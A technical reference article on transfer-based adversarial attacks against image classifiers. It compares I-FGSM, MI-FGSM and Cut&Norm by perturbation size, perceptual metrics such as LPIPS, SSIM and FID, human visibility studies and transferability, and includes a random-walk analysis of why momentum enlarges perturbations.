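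LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, estimates how different two images look. It runs both through a trained neural network and combines the differences between their activations at several layers, using weights learned from human judgements about which of two distorted images looks more like an original. Identical images score 0, and lower scores indicate greater similarity.

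Because LPIPS relies on a network, an attacker can fool it too. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) collected 12,227 cases in which everyone asked had chosen the same one of two distorted images as closer to the original. They then perturbed that image until a similarity measure rated the other one closer. Changes too small to notice could reverse the rankings of every measure they tested, traditional or learned. In one example, a root-mean-square change of 2.1 levels reversed the LPIPS ranking. The network behind LPIPS is often an ImageNet classifier, so a perturbation that transfers well between classifiers may raise LPIPS by more than its visibility warrants. LPIPS can also understate visible changes. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026), JPEG compression scored low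 on LPIPS although it left significant artefacts.

The Fréchet inception distance, FID, compares two collections of images. An Inception network turns each image into a list of features, and the program summarises each collection by the mean m and covariance matrix C of those features:

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½).

A lower FID is better. FID does not compare each altered image with its original, so it cannot show whether a particular image looks damaged, and a few badly damaged images may barely affect it. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) warns that FID is sensitive to preprocessing and to sample size when the set of adversarial images is small. The usual version has 2,048 features, but attack studies commonly use 1,000 images, too few to determine the full covariance matrix. The features also usually come from Inception v3,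 a common source model, so an attack built on that model may alter the features used to compute FID.

None of these scores has a fixed point at which a change becomes visible. The study of vision-language models just mentioned found a mean LPIPS of 0.067 and a mean SSIM of 0.892 at ε = 8, and some of the perturbations were perceptible on close inspection. For comparison, a near-lossless JPEG copy had an LPIPS of 0.006, and the two-pixel crop had 0.074. *RAID* (2025), a set of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, has similar averages at ε = 8, with LPIPS at 0.09 and SSIM at 0.85. These worsen to 0.24 and 0.63 at ε = 16, and to 0.40 and 0.47 at ε = 32. *RAID* avoids calling any of the perturbations imperceptible because a low score is not evidence about what people see.

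The measures can also disagree about which attack is better. In the study of image detectors, two versions of an attack with ε = 3 both had an SSIM of about 0.96, but their LPIPS values were 0.24 and 0.38. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports a case where the attack with the smallest L2 norm had an LPIPS of 0.022, while another attack with a larger norm had an LPIPS of 0.010 and a slightly higher SSIM.

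### Agreement with human judgement

A direct way to test visibility is to ask people. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed ten participants 40 images each, ten from each of four attacks, all with ε = 16. They told the participants that half of the images were perturbed, although all were, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. The table shows the results alongside each attack's average change, converted to the 0–255 scale.

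| Attack | Share of its images picked | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% | 13.8 |
| SSA-CWA | 54% | 15.3 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% | 9.9 |
| M-Attack | 30% | 7.9 |

Because every participant had to pick half of the images, the shares rank the attacks by visibility but are not detection rates. They confirm that visibility varies widely at a fixed ε. The average change separates the two more visible attacks from the two less visible ones, but it ranks the more visible pair in the wrong order by a wide margin. In a separate test that mixed M-Attack-V2 images with clean ones, participants identified 42 per cent of the perturbed images at ε = 16 and 27 per cent at ε = 8.

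Evidence conflicts on how well the perceptual measures match what people notice. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS and how easily people perceived adversarial examples. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, collected ratings from 346 people and found that none of 15 measures that compare an image with its original tracked the ratings reliably. The best correlations rarely exceeded 0.3, and the attack that people noticed most scored best on the measures.

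The two studies measured different things. The 2020 study covered seven kinds of attack at three strengths each, and its correlation appears to be calculated from the average for each combination. Averages over a wide range of strengths are much easier to predict than ratings of single images. In SCOOTER, people rated how real an image looked on a five-point scale, usually without seeing the original. A measure of distance from the original may predict such ratings poorly even if it predicts side-by-side comparisons well. SCOOTER also covered only unrestricted attacks, which recolour or regenerate parts of an image without a limit on pixel change. Its result is a strong reason not to trust a single score, but it does not show that LPIPS fails on the fine-grained noise of I-FGSM or MI-FGSM.

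Visibility also depends on what viewers expect to see. Attack papers often treat ε = 8 as small, but *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used it as the example of a highly perturbed image in the instructions for a survey of 330 people. Someone who has just seen such an example knows what kind of noise to look for.

### Equal budget or equal success

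There are two ways to compare the visibility of attacks. One fixes the perturbation budget and measures how much each attack changes the image. The other fixes the success rate and measures how much change each attack needs to reach it. The literature often mixes the two, even though a method can do worse on one and better on the other.

Dong and colleagues used the second kind of comparison. The success rate of MI-FGSM grew fastest as they raised ε from 1 to 40, so they concluded that it needs a smaller perturbation to reach a given success rate and that this perturbation will be harder to see. They kept the step size at 1, so the number of iterations grew with ε, and the curves show the combined effect of a larger budget and more iterations.

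Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks at equal ε and found that momentum roughly tripled the APD, from 3.2 to 9.8 at ε = 16. The findings are compatible because APD depends on both the budget ε and the fraction of it that the attack uses. At equal success, MI-FGSM uses a larger fraction of a smaller budget, so its APD is lower than I-FGSM's only if it needs less than about a third of I-FGSM's budget.

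The table gives a rough estimate based on the success rates that Dong and colleagues report for ResNet-152 at ε = 16: 25.3 per cent for FGSM, 16.2 for I-FGSM and 35.6 for MI-FGSM. It assumes that MI-FGSM's success rate is proportional to ε and that its APD stays at the same fraction of ε as in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

| Rival at ε = 16 | ε at which MI-FGSM equals its success | Estimated APD of MI-FGSM | APD of the rival |
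|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 11.4 | 7.0 | just under 16 |
| I-FGSM | 7.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 |

MI-FGSM needs a smaller budget than FGSM and changes pixel values less on average. It needs less than half the budget of I-FGSM but may still change pixel values more on average. The APD fractions come from targeted attacks on several source models, so the estimate could easily be wrong about the narrow gap with I-FGSM. The estimate does show that a smaller ε is not enough to establish that a perturbation is less visible.

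Wang, Feng and colleagues compared MI-FGSM with their own method, which limits the change to each frequency component of an image according to how sensitive people are to it. They first matched the two attacks at an average success rate of about 39 per cent on six unseen models, with ε = 14 for MI-FGSM. Ten volunteers saw each adversarial image beside its original for two seconds and rated it from 1 to 5. MI-FGSM averaged 2.12, close to the rating for poor quality with disturbing artefacts, and the frequency-based method averaged 3.80. The researchers then lowered the budget of MI-FGSM until both attacks scored about the same on FSIMc, another similarity measure. With quality matched this way, the frequency-based method succeeded 11.5 percentage points more often.

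In the same study, one-step FGSM with ε = 14 received a rating of 1.79 and succeeded 27.8 per cent of the time. MI-FGSM did better on both measures, which is consistent with the estimate above. The study did not test I-FGSM, so we cannot tell from it how much momentum itself adds to visibility.

### The whole trade-off

Attacks compared at one budget or one success rate may rank differently at another. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Perceptual Distortion Reduction Framework*, call it unfair to compare success at identical ε, since some methods succeed more often by perturbing more pixels. They plot success against SSIM instead, so a reader can fix either quantity and compare attacks on the other.

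The PDR framework adds SSIM to the attack's objective, with a threshold for how similar the image should stay to the original and a weight that adapts to each image. It also replaces the momentum update with the Adam optimiser. The table gives results for MI-FGSM with and without PDR, using three source models and MobileNet-v2 as the unseen target.

| Attack | Success rate | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
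| MI-FGSM, ε = 16 | 92.7% | 0.686 | 0.376 |
| MI-FGSM, ε = 8 | 80.6% | 0.872 | 0.255 |
| MI-FGSM, ε = 4 | 60.4% | 0.958 | 0.151 |
| MI-FGSM, ε = 2 | 38.7% | 0.987 | 0.067 |
| With PDR, threshold 0.92 | 91.5% | 0.918 | 0.333 |
| With PDR, threshold 0.96 | 85.4% | 0.958 | 0.276 |
| With PDR, threshold 0.98 | 80.2% | 0.974 | 0.228 |
| With PDR, threshold 0.999 | 72.9% | 0.984 | 0.180 |

For plain MI-FGSM, success falls as SSIM rises, and each further gain in SSIM requires a larger drop in success. Halving ε from 16 to 8 lowers success by 12 percentage points and raises SSIM by 0.19. Halving it from 4 to 2 lowers success by 22 points and raises SSIM by only 0.03. LPIPS improves more evenly, by about 0.1 at each halving.

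At a success rate of about 80 per cent, PDR raises SSIM from 0.872 to 0.974, which removes four fifths of the gap to a perfect score, but LPIPS improves only from 0.255 to 0.228. PDR optimises SSIM directly, so its SSIM scores are bound to overstate the quality of its images. At an SSIM of 0.958, PDR succeeds 85.4 per cent of the time and plain MI-FGSM 60.4 per cent, but the images are not of equal quality by LPIPS, which is nearly twice as high for PDR (0.276 against 0.151).

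## Why momentum changes more of the image within the same budget

At the usual settings (ε = 16, T = 10, α = 1.6), a sign step moves a pixel value by 1.6 whether I-FGSM or MI-FGSM takes it. The distance between the final value and the original one therefore depends only on how many steps went each way. If u steps went up and d went down, and the value never ran into 0 or 255, then

final change = α · (u − d).

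The difference u − d is the net number of steps. With ten steps, it is an even number from −10 to 10, so the final change can only be 0, ±3.2, ±6.4, ±9.6, ±12.8 or ±16. The average pixel discrepancy (APD), the mean absolute change over the image, is α times the average of |u − d|. Momentum doesn't change α or T, so it can raise the APD only by making more of the ten steps at a pixel value go in the same direction.

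### Two pixel values over ten steps

Suppose the normalised gradients at pixel value A, in some small unit, are +3, −2, +2, −2 and so on up to the tenth. I-FGSM follows the sign of each gradient, so it steps up five times and down five times and ends where it began. MI-FGSM with μ = 1 follows the sign of the running sum, which is 3, 1, 3, 1 and so on. The ten gradients almost cancel, but the first is one unit larger in magnitude than the rest, and this keeps the sum positive at every iteration. MI-FGSM therefore steps up ten times and reaches the limit of +16.

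At pixel value B, the first gradient is +3.5 and the other nine are −1. I-FGSM steps up once and down nine times, which lowers the value by 12.8 in total. The running sums of MI-FGSM are 3.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and so on down to −5.5, so it steps up four times and down six, which lowers the value by only 3.2. The first gradient delays the reversal by three iterations. In each of these, MI-FGSM steps up while I-FGSM steps down, which puts their results two steps further apart.

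| Pixel value | Gradients | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3, then −2 and +2 in turn | 0 | +16 |
| B | +3.5, then −1 nine times | −12.8 | −3.2 |
| Mean absolute change | | 6.4 | 9.6 |

Momentum thus enlarges some changes and shrinks others, and its effect on the whole image depends on how common each pattern is.

Both examples also fix the gradients in advance, whereas in a real attack each gradient depends on the current image. The two attacks take the same first step and so compute the same second gradient, but after that their images diverge. Suppose the loss peaks when a pixel has changed by +1, and the gradient is 1 minus the current change. I-FGSM steps to 1.6, overshooting the peak, then steps back to 0. It keeps alternating between the two values and ends at 0 after ten steps. MI-FGSM overshoots further, to 3.2, where the gradient is negative enough to make the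 accumulated sum negative and reverse the steps. Over ten steps the change swings between −1.6 and 3.2 and also ends at 0.

So momentum does not carry a pixel value to the limit when the value's own overshooting makes the gradient alternate. To reach the limit as A does, a value needs a gradient that barely depends on the value's own position. That is plausible in a deep network, where the gradient at one pixel value also depends on all the other values, which are changing at the same time.

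### What pure noise would do

The following calculation was made for this reference and is not a published result. It shows how far each of the two attacks would move a pixel value if its gradients carried no information. It assumes that the gradient at each iteration is an independent random number from the same distribution, symmetric around zero, so up and down are equally likely. Different pixel values can be related, because this does not affect the expected average.

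Each I-FGSM step is then a coin toss. The average absolute value of u − d over ten tosses is 10 · 252/1024, or about 2.46, where 252 is the number of ways to get five heads in ten tosses. Multiplying by 1.6 gives a mean absolute change of 3.9.

With μ = 1, each MI-FGSM step follows the sign of a running sum, and these sums form a random walk. Neighbouring sums share most of their terms, so they usually have the same sign. The second step reverses the first only if the second gradient has the opposite sign and is larger in magnitude. Each condition independently holds half the time, so the direction reverses a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for I-FGSM. Later reversals are rarer, and if the noise is normally distributed, the tenth step reverses the ninth only about 10 per cent of the time.

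The discrete arcsine law, a standard result on random walks, gives the probability that exactly k of the n running sums are positive:

P(k) = C(2k, k) · C(2n − 2k, n − k) / 4ⁿ.

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The net number of steps is 2k − n. The law holds for any symmetric distribution of the gradients, even if most are tiny and a few are huge, as long as no sum is ever exactly zero. The most likely outcomes are that all the sums are positive or that none is, and the least likely is that about half are. The table gives the percentage of pixel values that would end at each distance from the original.

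| Final change, up or down | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.6 | 6.1 |
| 3.2 | 41.0 | 12.3 |
| 6.4 | 23.4 | 13.1 |
| 9.6 | 8.8 | 14.7 |
| 12.8 | 2.0 | 18.5 |
| 16 | 0.2 | 35.2 |

The mean absolute change with momentum is 10.7, about 2.7 times that of I-FGSM. More than a third of the pixel values reach the limit, compared with almost none under I-FGSM, even though no pixel value had a preferred direction.

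The squared changes show where the difference comes from. If s₁ to sₙ are the steps, each +1 or −1, then

(s₁ + … + sₙ)² = n + 2 · (sum of sᵢsⱼ over all pairs i < j).

With coin tosses, the products of different steps average zero, so the mean square of the steps' sum is n. With momentum, the products are positive on average, and the mean square rises to n(n + 1)/2. For n = 2, the two steps agree three times in four, so their product averages ½ and the mean square is 2 + 2 · ½ = 3, which matches the formula. For n = 10, the mean squares are 10 without momentum and 55 with it, which correspond to root-mean-square changes of 5.1 and 11.9.

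The gap between I-FGSM and MI-FGSM widens with the number of iterations. As T grows and α = ε/T shrinks to match, the steps of I-FGSM cancel more completely, and its average change falls towards zero in proportion to 1/√T. The average change for MI-FGSM levels off at 2ε/π, which is 10.2 when ε = 16.

| Iterations T | Step size α | I-FGSM, mean change | MI-FGSM, mean change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
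| 5 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 10.7 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 10.4 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 1.3 | 10.2 |

Dong and colleagues found that within a fixed budget, I-FGSM transfers less well the more iterations it takes, and they attributed this to overfitting. If real gradients behave at all like the noise, the perturbation also shrinks as the number of iterations increases, which could account for part of the drop in transferability.

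### Measured changes

Zhang and colleagues measured APD values of 3.2 for I-FGSM and 9.8 for MI-FGSM in targeted attacks at these same settings, with μ = 1, averaged over four ensembles of three source models. These values correspond to 2 net steps out of 10 without momentum and about 6 with it. An average pixel value therefore moves six steps in one direction and four in the other under I-FGSM, and eight and two under MI-FGSM.

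The figures are nearly the same for every ensemble (3.2 to 3.3 and 9.7 to 9.9). The additions DI, TI and Po, tested in the same experiments, also change them little. The images in the last two columns come from eight source models, two of them adversarially trained.

| Combined with | I-FGSM, three sources | MI-FGSM, three sources | I-FGSM, eight sources | MI-FGSM, eight sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
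| nothing | 3.2 | 9.8 | 3.4 | 9.9 |
| DI | 3.2 | 10.1 | 3.3 | 10.1 |
| TI | 3.3 | 9.7 | 4.3 | 9.6 |
| TI and DI | 3.3 | 10.1 | 4.0 | 10.2 |
| TI, DI and Po | 3.3 | 10.1 | 4.1 | 10.2 |

The only visible shift is that I-FGSM rises to 4.0 or above with TI in the eight-source tests. In those tests, TI smooths the gradient over a window 15 pixels wide instead of 5. Averaging over more neighbours probably steadies the gradient's sign at each pixel value, much as averaging over iterations already does in MI-FGSM, so MI-FGSM has less to gain from it.

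A second group, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021), reached a similar result for untargeted attacks in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*. They report root-mean-square changes at ε = 16 of around 7 for PGD and around 12 for both PGD with momentum and the Nesterov variant. The noise calculation gives 5.1 for PGD and 11.9 for PGD with momentum. FGSM is at the maximum of 16.

Chen and colleagues attribute the low figure for PGD to sparse gradients, which are very large at a few pixels and small at most others. But if the attack takes sign steps, small gradients matter only because their signs are unreliable, as Zhang and colleagues argue, which makes the steps cancel.

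Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) measured imperceptibility with FID in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*. At ε = 8, with ResNet-34 as the source model and ten iterations, FID was 11.7 for I-FGSM and 30.3 for MI-FGSM. It was higher still for successors that average more gradients per iteration, at 40.5 for VMI-FGSM and 43.4 for EMI-FGSM. Less noisy gradients should make the steps point the same way more often, so a larger perturbation is one likely cause of the higher FID.

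Larger pixel changes are not the only possible reason that momentum raises FID. Momentum also raised the success rate on Inception v3 from 20.6 to 36.8 per cent in these tests, and a perturbation that transfers to an Inception classifier may well disturb the Inception features used to compute FID. The result for PGD supports this explanation. If PGD's random start spanned the whole budget of 8, it alone would change pixel values by 4 on average, about twice what the noise calculation gives for I-FGSM, yet PGD's FID was only 13.0. FID seems to respond more to changes that mislead networks than to plain noise, so it probably overstates how much more visible momentum makes the perturbation.

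The pattern extends beyond MI-FGSM. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* cites a benchmark of 23 transfer attacks at ε = 16 in which many of the strong attacks appeared more perceptible than plain PGD.

### What the agreement with noise means

The noise calculation gives an APD of 3.9 and 10.7, compared with the 3.2 and 9.8 that Zhang and colleagues measured. A large change under momentum therefore does not require consistent gradients. Each accumulated gradient contains the previous one, so even random fluctuations produce long runs of steps in one direction. An attack can use 60 per cent of its budget without having found a direction in which the loss keeps rising.

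I-FGSM's measured APD is too low for gradient signs to be strongly consistent between iterations across most of the image. If the gradient at every pixel value kept the same sign, both attacks would move every value by 16, and momentum would add nothing. The APD gap exists because I-FGSM's steps mostly cancel. Independent support for this comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues, who found almost no cosine similarity between gradients from different iterations.

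But gradients that are not random can produce the same averages. Suppose that in an image a fifth of the pixel values have gradients of constant sign, 41 per cent behave like pixel value A, and the rest have the gradients +1, −2, +2, −2 and so on. In that last group the running sums alternate between 1 and −1, so MI-FGSM ends at 0 there, as I-FGSM does. The image's APD would be 3.2 without momentum and 9.8 with it, which match the measured values.

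The gradients must contain much information, because the attacks work. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, I-FGSM made the source models predict the chosen wrong label 91 per cent of the time, which random steps of this size would almost never do. Weak signals at very many pixel values can together have a large effect on the output while barely changing the APD. If each gradient were a constant 0.2 plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the mean change under I-FGSM would rise only from 3.9 to 4.4.

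Both measured values are slightly below the noise figures. Part of the shortfall must come from pixel values near 0 or 255 that reached the end of the allowed range. The rest may arise because real steps reverse somewhat more often than random ones, as they would if some values overshoot their own peaks.

### Stopping rules, larger steps and random starts

All these figures apply when both attacks take the same number of steps and the step sizes add up to ε. If either condition changes, the gap can narrow or even reverse.

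In the main experiment by Chen and colleagues, each attack ran until the loss on the source model reached a set value. They compared seven optimisers, and gradient descent with momentum produced a smaller root-mean-square change than plain gradient descent. Their update formula for these runs has no sign function, so the result may not carry over directly to MI-FGSM, but the likely reason applies to any attack. They describe momentum as converging faster, and an attack that reaches the required loss sooner also stops sooner, before its similarly directed steps have moved the image far. The larger change therefore arises when momentum is run for a fixed number of iterations, as it is in nearly all transfer studies.

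When the step size α is larger than ε/T, clipping can limit the perturbation. This happens much more often with MI-FGSM, so larger steps increase its average change less than they increase I-FGSM's. With ten steps of 4 at ε = 16, the noise calculation gives 8.2 for I-FGSM, twice as much as with steps of 1.6. No attack can exceed 16, so momentum can then at most double the change. With α = 32, every step moves each pixel value to one of its two limits, and both attacks have an APD of 16.

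A random start also narrows the gap, because it increases the change PGD makes without momentum. At ε = 16, PGD then starts with an average change of about 8, and ten random steps of 1.6, with clipping, raise it to only a little over 8. MI-FGSM ends at 10.7, so the difference is closer to 30 per cent than to a factor of three. Comparing MI-FGSM with PGD can therefore understate what momentum adds. The PGD runs by Chen and colleagues probably had no random start, since noise across the whole budget has a root-mean-square size of 9.2, well above the 7 they report.

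One published comparison has the opposite order. In the opening figure of *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Stealth Preservation*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, SSIM is slightly better for MI-FGSM (0.64) than for PGD (0.61) on adversarial images built on ResNet-50 from CIFAR-10. The iterative attacks in the paper's experiments take 15 steps of 1.6, which could move a pixel by up to 24 in total, so clipping can limit the change at ε = 16. Zhang and colleagues describe PGD as starting from random noise, but their printed formula starts from the clean image.

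Neither point is enough to explain the reversal. For 15 such steps, the noise calculation gives a mean change of about 12 for MI-FGSM, a little over 8 for PGD with a random start, and 5 for PGD without one. But momentum may have moved more neighbouring pixels together in this case, and an even brightening lowers SSIM less than grain of the same size.

The figure is also a poor guide to the average. The paper's tables report a single score, the attack success rate multiplied by SSIM. For MI-FGSM on CIFAR-10, with ResNet-50 as both source and target, that score is 85.6 per cent. A success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the SSIM must be at least 0.856, far above the 0.64 in the figure. The tables contain no results for PGD, so it remains unknown which attack has the higher average SSIM over the whole test set. The example does show that a larger APD does not always come with a lower SSIM.

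### A claim that momentum makes perturbations harder to see

Haque, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* that momentum improves visual quality by stabilising the perturbation and reducing artefacts. Their attack, SD-MIAE, starts from a text prompt, such as "A high-quality image of a hamster", instead of a photograph. The image generator Stable Diffusion turns the prompt into a picture. The first phase adjusts the token embedding of the class name, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model, so that a ResNet-50 classifier mislabels the picture. The second phase applies the MI-FGSM update to the picture's pixels, with α = ε/T.

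SD-NAE, an earlier attack, adjusts only the embedding. On 100 pictures from ten classes, it caused an error 44 per cent of the time and SD-MIAE 79 per cent, with μ = 1 and ε = 0.2. The mean squared difference between the original and adversarial pictures was also lower for SD-MIAE at every stage that Haque and colleagues measured.

We can learn little about momentum from this result, because a change to the embedding can produce a different picture. In the examples, SD-NAE turned a hamster into a human and a fountain into a forest. Two unrelated pictures differ in almost every pixel, even when both are clean. To isolate the effect of momentum, one would run SD-MIAE with μ = 0 and μ = 1, keeping everything else equal, and measure how much the pixels change.

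Haque and colleagues varied μ but recorded only the error rate. At ε = 0.03, it rose from 44 per cent with μ = 0 to 62 per cent with μ = 1, and stayed there for larger μ. They also print sample pictures for increasing ε, some with momentum and some without, but give no similarity scores.

Even the effect on the error rate is hard to generalise to other attacks, because the pixel phase of SD-MIAE evidently does not behave like an ordinary I-FGSM attack. The error rate was already 44 per cent at ε = 0, so the pixel phase apparently added nothing to it at ε = 0.03 without momentum. SD-MIAE clips pixel values to between 0 and 1, so 0.03 equals about 8 brightness levels. In tests by Tao and colleagues, I-FGSM at ε = 8 fooled its own source model 99.6 per cent of the time.

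On the same scale, ε = 0.2 is 51 levels, more than three times the usual budget. By the noise calculation, the average change would be about 33 levels, well above the limit for smooth areas in the model of noticeable change from image compression. Haque and colleagues use "imperceptible" in a broader sense that includes the picture still matching its class name. They checked by eye that each picture they counted still resembled its class, but a picture of a hamster covered in visible grain would also pass that check.

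A weaker form of Haque and colleagues' claim could still hold if the attacks with and without momentum were compared at the same error rate. Without momentum, the error rate reached only 89 per cent at ε = 1, the full pixel range, whereas with momentum it reached 100 per cent. But a smaller ε does not necessarily mean a smaller average change, and they did not compare pixel changes at matched error rates.

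## When the extra perturbation is redundant

Part of a perturbation is redundant if an attacker could remove it without making the attack less successful, so what counts as redundant depends on the attacker's goal. Suppose an attack moves an image in a straight line. The source model misclassifies the image once it is 2 units from the original, and an unseen target model does so only once it is 6 units away. If the attack stops at 10 units, 8 of them are redundant if it only had to fool the source model, and 4 are redundant if it also had to fool the target model.

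### Fooling only the source model

*PGD-Imp* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) treats all change beyond the source model's decision boundary as redundant, and its version of PGD stops as soon as it crosses that boundary. The attack starts from the clean image and takes sign steps that grow steadily and add up to ε. With ε = 8 and T = 100, the first step is about 0.0016 and the last about 0.16. After each step, the attack rounds the image to whole pixel values, as an 8-bit file requires. Once the rounded image differs from the original, the attack checks whether it fools the model, and stops if it does.

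A pixel value's steps must add up to half a level before rounding can change it, which takes at least 25 iterations. Against ResNet-50, the attack stopped after 34 iterations on average, by which point a value could have moved by at most 0.94 of a level. The largest change in the finished images was therefore one level, and the reported L2 norm implies that about two thirds of the values did not change. The success rate was 100 per cent, with an average LPIPS of 0.0003.

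Li and colleagues also tested the two modifications separately at ε = 2. The L2 norms in the table are for pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Average iterations | Success rate | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100 | 100.0% | 2.44 |
| PGD with growing steps | 100 | 99.9% | 1.75 |
| PGD with early stopping | 9.9 | 100.0% | 1.60 |
| PGD with both | 56.3 | 99.9% | 0.86 |

Early stopping alone reduced the norm by a third without lowering the success rate, so that third was redundant for fooling ResNet-50. By the same standard, nearly all of an MI-FGSM perturbation is redundant, since at ε = 16 it changes pixel values by about 10 on average.

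Li and colleagues report no transfer tests, but other work suggests that such images would transfer poorly. *HORNET* (Wu, Cinà and colleagues, 2025) explains that attacks of this kind leave the image close to the source model's boundary, so a target model with a slightly different boundary may still classify it correctly. *TREND* (2020) gives an example from the Carlini–Wagner attack, where a parameter κ sets how far the wrong class must outscore the true one. At κ = 0, the attack accepts barely misclassified images, and these transferred poorly. Raising κ to 30 improved transfer but increased the perturbation's L2 norm and the largest change to any pixel value.

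HORNET looks for the smallest budget that fools a particular target model. It builds an adversarial image on a source model, tries it on the target, and doubles ε until the target makes a mistake. It then narrows the range by repeatedly trying the midpoint. Each trial uses one query, and the search shows how much of the budget was unnecessary for fooling that target with that image.

An attacker who cannot query the target model doesn't know where its decision boundary lies and has to leave a margin, which will be too large for some images and too small for others. Redundancy in transfer attacks can therefore only be judged on average. A perturbation is partly redundant if a smaller one transfers just as often across many images and models.

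### Does momentum transfer better because it changes more?

If MI-FGSM transfers well only because its perturbations are larger, the extra perturbation is not redundant for transfer. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of perturbation size on transfer in three experiments with seven optimisers, four source models and nine target models, all at ε = 16.

In the experiment described earlier, where every attack ran until the loss on the source model reached a set value, the two momentum methods made the smallest root-mean-square changes to the images and transferred worst. Adam and its relatives, which adapt the step size for each pixel value, made the largest changes and transferred best. Momentum thus lost its advantage over plain gradient descent when it no longer produced a larger perturbation. Larger changes did not always transfer better, since plain gradient descent changed the images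 more than M-SVAG but transferred less well.

Chen and colleagues then enlarged the perturbations directly, by adding a term to the loss that rewards distance from the original:

J(x′, y) + γ · ‖x′ − x‖₂.

The gradient of the new term points away from the original image, so it pushes each pixel further in the direction it has already moved. The attacks stopped at the same cross-entropy loss as before, so the source model was no more wrong about the new images than about the old ones. Yet transfer improved for every optimiser and every source model. This is the clearest evidence that extra perturbation can help against other models even when it is redundant for fooling the source model.

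In the last experiment, every attack stopped at a root-mean-square change of 15. For a given source model, attacks using almost any of the optimisers transferred about equally well, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of optimiser hardly matters once the size is fixed. But 15 is close to the maximum of 16, so most pixel values had moved nearly as far as they could. The experiment does not show whether an attack could match momentum's transfer success with a root-mean-square change of only 7, where PGD usually ends.

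A larger perturbation does not guarantee better transfer either. FGSM makes the largest possible change, yet it transferred less well than MI-FGSM in the tests by Dong and colleagues. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* proposes that an attacker should be willing to depart from the original attack direction to get a larger norm, but that the direction still matters because it transfers far better than random noise. If direction and size can partly replace each other, a better-chosen perturbation might transfer as well as MI-FGSM's with less change.

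### Cut&Norm: less change without momentum

Zhang and colleagues claim to have found such a perturbation. They see the larger average pixel discrepancy (APD) of MI-FGSM as an unwanted side effect of using momentum to repair unreliable gradient signs. Their alternative, Cut&Norm, generalizes the momentum-free attack described earlier. Each iteration works as follows.

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current image.
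2. Cut: choose a threshold t so that a given percentage of the absolute gradient values lie below it. Replace every value above t by t and every value below −t by −t.
3. Norm: divide the result by its mean absolute value, so that the average entry has size 1.
4. Multiply by α = ε/T, add the result to the perturbation (or subtract it in a targeted attack), and clip the perturbation at ±ε.

The table shows a single update with α = 1.6 for four pixel values whose gradients are 0.1, −0.2, 0.5 and −3.2.

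| Threshold t | Changes to the four values |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1.6, −1.6, +1.6, −1.6 |
| 0.5 | +0.5, −1.0, +2.5, −2.5 |
| none | +0.2, −0.3, +0.8, −5.1 |

All three updates have a mean absolute change of 1.6. A very low threshold reproduces the sign step, so FGSM is a special case of Cut&Norm. Success generally increased with the threshold, so the final form drops the cut altogether:

δ ← Clip(δ + α · g / mean|g|),

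where δ is the perturbation. If the four gradients stayed the same for ten iterations, this rule would change the values by 1.6, −3.2, 8 and −16, because the largest would reach the limit after four steps and stay there. The average change would be 7.2. Ten sign steps would change every value by 16.

The table lists the average transfer success rates of the targeted attacks by Zhang and colleagues alongside the APD at ε = 16, with and without TI and DI. The adversarially trained targets were tested on images from eight source models, and the ordinary targets on images from three.

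| Set-up | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Cut&Norm, final form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary targets, no additions | 0.8% at APD 3.2 | 3.5% at 9.8 | 5.0% at 3.8 |
| Ordinary targets, TI and DI | 11.8% at 3.3 | 22.6% at 10.1 | 28.5% at 4.0 |
| Adversarially trained targets, TI and DI | 11.1% at 4.0 | 14.1% at 10.2 | 37.1% at 4.6 |

(For the last row, the paper's prose gives 17.7 per cent for MI-FGSM and 40.2 per cent for Cut&Norm. The figures here come from its tables.)

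Cut&Norm's perturbation was less than half as large as MI-FGSM's in every row, so MI-FGSM's level of transfer evidently doesn't require such a large perturbation, at least on average in this setting.

On ResNet-152, the exception mentioned earlier, MI-FGSM was ahead in four of the five set-ups. In the set-up with no additions, it led by only one image out of 1,000.

ResNet-152 was probably the exception because it differed most from its three source models, which were all Inception networks or Inception-ResNet hybrids. Each of the other targets was related to two of its sources. A larger margin should help most when the target's decision boundary lies far from those of the sources, so the extra perturbation may have helped against ResNet-152 but been redundant against the other targets. One target model is too few to confirm this.

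### Objections to the Cut&Norm result

Cut&Norm drops both the momentum and the sign used in MI-FGSM, so separating their effects would also require testing proportional steps with momentum. Zhang and colleagues suggest that momentum might even harm their method, but their tables do not include this combination. Momentum did improve transfer without the sign in the L2 experiment by Dong and colleagues, so the redundant change may come mainly from the sign step, which ignores the size of each gradient.

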